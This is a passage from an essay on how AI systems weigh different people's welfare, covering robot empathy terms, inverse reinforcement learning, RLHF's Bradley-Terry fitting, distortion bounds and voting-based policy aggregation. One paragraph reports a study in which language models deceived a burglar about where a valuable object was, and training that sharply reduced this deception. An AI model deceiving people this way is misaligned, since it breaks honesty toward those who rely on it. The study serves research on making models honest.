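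If Millidge is right, some AI systems with learned rewards may care about others to some extent without anyone intending it. How much they cared would depend on how similarly they represented themselves and others. Such a system might respond strongly to a humanoid robot with a dented arm and weakly to an injured octopus. The strength of its response would reflect resemblance to itself, so we would still have to find out which was worse off, and whether the robot could be badly off at all.

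Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, deliberately made language models' representations of self and other more similar in order to make the models more honest. They gave the models pairs of prompts about planning a theft that differed only in whether the planner was "you" or Bob, and trained them to reduce the average squared difference between their internal activations for the two prompts. In the test, a burglar asked which room contained an expensive object that the model also wanted, and the model could send him to the wrong one. Deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest of the three models, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in the larger two.

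The training reduces a distance between activations but does not estimate how well off anyone is. A model could have identical activations for "I am hurt" and "Bob is hurt" and attach no importance to either. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that later versions could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's. That would make the method more like the other systems in this section, and it would share their problems. The squared difference shrinks equally whether the model represents its own preferences more like the user's or the user's more like its own. In the second case, the model might assume that the user wants what it wants, as Ann does when she cooks Bob a curry because she loves curry.

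### What a designer has to specify

Most of these systems choose actions by some version of

own value + w × k × v(other's state).

Here v describes what is good or bad for the other agent, k converts that agent's gains and losses into the units of the first term, and w is the weight given to them. None of the systems learns all three from the other agent.

The designer first has to decide whose tastes v should follow. The robot's own experience is a sensible guide to falls and collisions, but not to wall sockets. For food or company, the robot needs to know what the other agent likes, and *EMOTE* shows that it can learn some of this by watching. Random tastes are useful when the robot knows only that the other agent is stuck.

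A robot's own value function is a reasonable source of units for another's welfare only if the other is harmed in the same way as the robot. Suppose a delivery robot has a reward of −10 for damage to its own arm and counts a pedestrian's broken arm as −10 too. A mechanic can replace the robot's arm within hours, and the robot may not feel anything when it breaks. If it doesn't, the −10 represents a repair bill and a late parcel, and the designer has equated a person's injury with those.

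The designers chose −50 for the pedestrian, five times the figure for the robot's arm. This could mean that the injury is five times as bad and counts equally, that it is equally bad and counts five times as much, or that it is ten times as bad and counts half as much. The robot behaves the same way in each case, since only the product of w and k affects its behaviour. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem have the same ambiguity.

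Recording the two numbers separately is still useful because they are set for different reasons. Evidence about injuries can change k, while w is a moral choice. If a designer gives a cat a smaller product of k and w than a child, other people should be able to ask whether she thinks the cat suffers less or matters less. A separate weight also helps with exploitation, since we might want an agent to stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, but not by concluding that the partner's losses have become smaller.

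Choosing a value for w does not settle whether the robot may knock a pedestrian over without his consent or compensation, no matter how many parcels arrive on time as a result.

Finally, the designer must specify how the other agent can correct the estimate. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting it signal when it has incurred a large negative reward. A robot would then quickly learn that someone dislikes what it likes. A person could also inspect *EMOTE*'s recoloured scenes. If she saw that the robot had replaced her insulin with a battery in the scene, she could object before it acted. A cat can't inspect a picture, but the designer can make the robot treat the cat's running away as a reason to change its estimate.

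Corrections of this kind mostly concern v. People can also correct the relative sizes of their own losses, for instance by telling the robot that they would rather wait an hour than have it run over their foot. To correct k, they would have to state how bad the foot injury would be on the robot's scale, which raises the problem of differing reporting functions again. Capping everyone's worst report at the same number would limit exaggeration, but that would mean adopting the equal-ranges rule.

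A robot can avoid part of this problem by responding to some signals the same way however strong they are. If a pedestrian shouts "stop", the robot can stop without estimating how much he would mind being hit. This works well when stopping is safe and has few drawbacks, but it doesn't help when two people are in the robot's path and it can avoid only one of them.

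## Machines that combine many people's preferences

A robot that can avoid hitting only one of two people has to weigh one person's injury against the other's. Machines that serve several people usually face milder conflicts. Ann may want the household robot to vacuum in the morning, and Bob in the evening. If neither says how much this matters, the robot has to infer it from what they do.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

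In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would make someone's observed behaviour the best available. If it finds one for Ann, it can pursue her goals without anyone having written them down. But her behaviour doesn't determine the function's scale because, as with the delivery robot, multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Her behaviour may also fit quite different functions. For example, a function that gives every outcome a reward of 0 fits any behaviour, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

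The undetermined scale doesn't matter if the robot serves only Ann. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that it does matter when a robot adds up several people's inferred rewards, because doubling one person's rewards can change which behaviour has the highest total. Doubling Bob's rewards could move the vacuuming from the morning to the evening, just as tripling his utilities moved the concert ticket from Ann to him. *EMOTE*, which learned another agent's tastes from its moves, had the same limitation.

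The program has to output numbers, so its programmer needs a convention, such as setting each person's lowest reward to 0 and highest to 1. This convention is the equal-ranges rule, even if the programmer thinks of it as a technical detail.

In 2020, Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied robots that serve several people, a problem they called "multi-principal assistance games". The robot watched people act and then maximised the sum of their payoffs. The researchers worried mainly that people might mislead the robot by pretending to want something else. Adding the payoffs together presupposes that one person's are in the same units as another's.

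So far Ann and Bob have always done what was best for them. Real people make mistakes, and we might be able to use these to infer the scale of their rewards, which we can't infer from perfect behaviour. If people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, we could measure how much is at stake by how often they make mistakes.

### Consistency as a unit of utility

Developers use this idea when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward to these choices, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers with a high reward. The usual way to fit the reward is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability

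P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)])).

Here u is the person's utility, and β describes how strongly their choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 1, the person chooses x half the time if the two answers are equally good, 73% of the time if x is better by 1, and 99% of the time if x is better by 4.6. Conversely, if someone chooses x with probability p, the difference in utility is ln[p/(1 − p)] divided by β.

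If we assume everybody has the same β, this provides the common unit that lotteries could not. A difference of 1 is the difference at which a person chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and we can apply this definition to anyone. But choices reveal only the product of β and the difference, as Albarracin and colleagues showed for their agents. Using one β for everybody therefore assumes that people who choose equally consistently have equally much at stake.

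The model then underestimates how strongly a careless chooser prefers one option to another. Suppose Ann chooses x 95% of the time, which makes her difference 2.94 when β is 1. Bob would do the same if he were paying attention, but he is tired and clicks at random 40% of the time. He therefore chooses x 77% of the time, and the model estimates his difference as 1.21.

Consistency also depends on how easy it is to see which option is better. Almost anyone would choose £10.01 over £10 every time, although the extra penny hardly matters. A patient may waver between two treatments because she can't tell which will work, even if one of them would save her life. Stakes and consistency are probably still connected, since people often take more care when more depends on the choice. But the connection would have to be equally strong in everyone before we could use consistency as a unit.

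### The same choices, two winners

Most training programs don't estimate each rater's utilities separately. They pool everyone's choices and fit one reward, as if all the choices came from a single person. This can reverse the result, as the following example shows:

| | Share of raters | How often they choose x | Utility difference in favour of x, if β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 99% | 4.60 |
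| Second group | 60% | 15% | −1.73 |

The average difference is 0.4 × 4.60 − 0.6 × 1.73, or about 0.80 in favour of x. But raters choose x at a pooled rate of 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 15%, or 48.6%, and a single reward fitted to that rate gives y a higher value than x by about 0.06.

The second group is one and a half times as large as the first, so x has the higher average utility only if each person in the first group would gain more than 1.5 times as much from x as each person in the second would lose. With a shared β, the ratio of gain to loss is 4.60 to 1.73, or about 2.65. The pooled rate depends only on how far each group's rate is from 50%. These distances are 49 and 35 percentage points, a ratio of 1.4, which is below 1.5, so the pooled rate favours y. It measures total welfare only if people's stakes are proportional to these distances. Someone who always chooses x would then have hardly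 more at stake than someone who chooses it 99% of the time.

Averaging rests on the opposite assumption about very consistent people, so a few more careful choices can change the result a great deal. If the first group chose x 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, their difference would rise from 4.60 to 6.91. If they never chose y, it would be infinite.

The average doesn't settle the matter either if the groups differ in β. Suppose a given difference in utility has only half as much effect on the second group's choices, perhaps because they are tired. Their loss from x is then 3.47 instead of 1.73, and y has the higher average. This happens whenever their β is below about 57% of the first group's. The choices are the same whether or not the groups differ in β, so we can't use them to determine which case we are in.

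One could also read the pooled rate as the result of a vote and give y because more people voted for it. That is a defensible way to treat the raters, but it doesn't require claiming that y does them more good.

When there are more than two answers, a single fitted reward ranks them by a form of the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics back to the logician Ernst Zermelo. The ranking can change if the data contain many near-copies of one answer, much as listing the opera twice changed the winner under equal variance.

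### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly a method can do when it learns from pooled choices. They measure this by

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves,

taking the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

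Even so, if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. Some loss is unavoidable because large differences in utility affect choices less, relative to their size, than small ones. When β is 5, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 62%. A difference ten times as large raises it from 50% to 99%, which is only about four times the increase. Four people who care a little can therefore cancel out one person who cares ten times as much as each of them.

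Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. The first group chooses A over another answer 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. But A has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. Since the pooled choices don't distinguish A, a method that has to pick from many answers will probably miss it, and users will get 40% of the utility they could have had.

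A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. The proof uses two straight lines to bound the Bradley-Terry curve. If W is average utility, then for any x and y

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ β[L × W(x) − ℓ × W(y)],

where P is now the pooled probability, L is the curve's steepest slope, ¼, and ℓ is its average slope as the difference in utility goes from 0 to 1. Let x be the Nash mixture and y the best possible one. The left side can't be negative, because y doesn't beat x more than half the time. So W(y)/W(x) is at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

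Gölz and colleagues show that standard RLHF can do worse. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour, the distortion is at most the square of the best possible value. In practice, developers set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

For example, let β be 5. Suppose 97% of users get 0.2 from answer a, nothing from b and 1 from c, while the other 3% get 1 from b and nothing from a or c. Against c, b wins 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%, because the small group strongly prefers b. If c appears in the data several hundred times as often as a or b, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c, so b gets the higher reward. Suppose also that the model hardly ever writes c, and the limit on training prevents it from doing so much more often. It then chooses mainly between a and b, and it chooses b,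 even though the average utility of a is more than six times as high and users who compare the two directly prefer a 71% of the time.

In this case, the raters mostly judged answers that the model would not give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies a version of RLHF that caps the learned rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the model's own output, whichever is larger divided by the other. If that ratio is at most 100, B is about 4.6, and raising the limit to 10,000 only doubles B. When there is no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually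 break down just because users disagree.

The reassessment makes standard RLHF look much better and suggests a practical remedy, collecting comparisons of the answers a model actually gives. But both sets of bounds concern the worst case, so they don't measure how much welfare any particular model loses.

They also measure loss on a scale that the choices don't establish. In the example with 20% and 80% of users, suppose the larger group gets a utility of 1 from every answer except a, but has a β of 0.5 instead of 5. Its choices stay the same, but the other answers now have an average utility of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a, so a is the worst answer instead of the best. The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer wouldn't change anyone's choices or gains, but in the original example the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.1.

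### Trying to recover the average

Since no method can find the best average for every possible population, one response is to look for a condition under which a method can. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) begins with an example of how pooling can fail. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10, an average loss of 2.3. When β is 1, people still choose the option about 51% of the time, so a single fitted reward favours it. Larger losses don't change this, because the 30% already almost never choose the option.

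Aouad and colleagues also show that, for certain kinds of data, a pooled fit amounts to a weighted average of people's utilities that gives less weight to decisive people. A rater's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs of answers, where p is the probability that they choose the first answer. On the pair that divided our two groups, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for someone in the first group and 0.13 for someone in the second. Aouad and colleagues regard this as a bias against the people who care most. They are right if all raters share the same β, but if decisive raters are merely more careful, giving them less weight may bring the result closer to the true average.

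Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes how the program scores its mistakes. Standard training adjusts a reward until its predicted probabilities match the choices. The sign estimator instead picks the reward that puts the chosen answer first as often as possible, regardless of the size of the difference. This works if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. When two answers have the same average utility, people on opposite sides cancel out, and each answer wins exactly 50% of the pooled comparisons. Raising one answer's average pushes its rate above 50%, so the answer that wins most of the comparisons also has the higher average.

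The sign estimator would not help with our two groups. The first is 3.80 above the average difference of 0.80 and the second is 2.53 below it, so their utilities are not symmetric. Most choices favour y, and the estimator would also choose y.

Even when the condition holds, the estimator recovers the order of the averages but not the sizes of the differences between them. When utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features, the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. That is slow, but Aouad and colleagues point out that earlier methods for such general populations become much slower as the number of features grows.

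They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each a language model given a summary of a real person's answers to a long survey. They asked each model how likely that person would be to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs, and used these probabilities to work out a utility function for each simulated person. They then generated choices and tried to recover the average utility function from them. The standard method disagreed with the true average about which answer was better in 12% of pairs. The sign estimator disagreed in 8%, even though the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry condition.

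This is encouraging evidence that the estimator works even when the conditions assumed in its proof don't hold. But the "true" average came from choice probabilities, on the assumption that a simulated person who was more certain had more at stake. The test could therefore show that the estimator recovers an average on that scale, but not that the scale measures how much an answer matters to anyone.

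### Keeping track of who said what

Another way to avoid the problems of pooling is to collect more comparisons from each person. Suppose every rater in our two groups judged x against y twice, independently. About 84% would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% in a population where everyone chose x 48.6% of the time. So two comparisons from each person, unlike one, can distinguish people who disagree from people who are indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mix of preferences in a population.

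They also mention timing the raters, since how long a choice takes may reflect how strongly someone prefers one answer. But people differ in how fast they read and click, so comparing their times requires the same kind of assumption that List needed to compare people's pulses.

Once a program has estimated each person's utilities, someone has to decide how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum, citing Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as support, and lets the designer choose the weights. It represents the effects of a model's decisions as a single list of numbers, which can be used to calculate how much each person gains compared with random decisions. The designer can then maximise the weighted total while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

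This makes the moral choices easier to inspect, but the individual utilities are still estimated with a Bradley-Terry model that uses the same β for everyone. If Bob is careless, his estimated utilities will be too small, and he will count for less even if the designer gives him the same weight as Ann.

Because a weighted sum also rewards exaggeration, Wojtowicz and colleagues consider holding a vote on each decision, counting only which option each person prefers. This removes the reason to exaggerate but ignores how much people care. In our example, if each person votes for the answer they usually choose, y wins by 60% to 40%.

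Some conflicts disappear if the machine can treat people differently. Suppose half of users get 1 from a first answer and 0 from a second, and the other half get the reverse. Giving everyone the same mixture of answers then yields an average of 0.5. If the machine has information about which group each user is in, it can give everyone 1 without comparing one person's gain with another's.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this to groups that may overlap, such as users who are both students and parents. Its method learns from one comparison per person. With enough data, it achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best single mixture for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's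 distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure how well off people were with the coffee they got. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. They acknowledge that the bound assumes the same β for everybody. The experiment also assumes that one point on the rating scale is worth the same to each coffee drinker. The approach can't help Ann and Bob if the robot vacuums only once a day and the noise fills the house.

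### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Because inferred rewards have no fixed scale, Alamdari and colleagues don't add them together. Instead, they borrow rules from voting that give the same result however we rescale each person's rewards.

A robot's policy specifies what it will do in every situation, and there are too many possible policies to list on a ballot. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often the robot would be in each situation and take each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a geometric region. They measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the fraction of the region's volume that consists of policies the person likes less. In their version of the Borda count, a policy's score is the sum of these fractions over everyone.

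Suppose a robot can divide an hour in any proportion between tidying Ann's study and changing the dressing on Bob's wound, and each of them wants as much of its time as possible. If Ann gets a share s of the hour, she prefers that division to a fraction s of all possible divisions, and Bob prefers it to a fraction 1 − s. These fractions always add up to 1, so the Borda count scores every division equally.

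Another of their rules, the proportional veto core, lets any group of people veto a share of policies equal to its share of the population. Ann and Bob can each veto the half of the policies they like least, which leaves only an equal division. The result would be the same if Bob wanted his own study tidied. The rule can't take account of the infection he may get if the robot leaves after half an hour, because by design it doesn't use the size of anyone's gains or losses.

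Options that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose the robot could spend part of the hour standing still, which is worth nothing to either Ann or Bob. If it gives Ann a share s of the hour and Bob the rest, Ann now prefers this to a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of all policies, and Bob prefers it to a fraction 1 − s². With an equal division, each of them prefers it to 75% of policies, for a total of 1.5. Giving the whole hour to one of them still scores 1, so the Borda count now selects the equal division. Arrow's independence condition would rule out effects like this.

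As with equal variance, the result can also change if the designers list equivalent options separately, such as two ways of tidying the study.

Finding the winner under some of these rules is computationally hard, though Alamdari and colleagues solve practical cases with standard optimisation software. The rule that most impressed them in their experiments guarantees each person a policy they prefer to at least a certain fraction of the other policies. This guarantee is attractive to people who share a robot and don't trust one another's claims about how much they care. It gives them equal claims on the robot's time, which may be fair for two healthy flatmates. If Bob's wound should come first, the designer has to compare his need with Ann's using something other than their rankings of the robot's policies.
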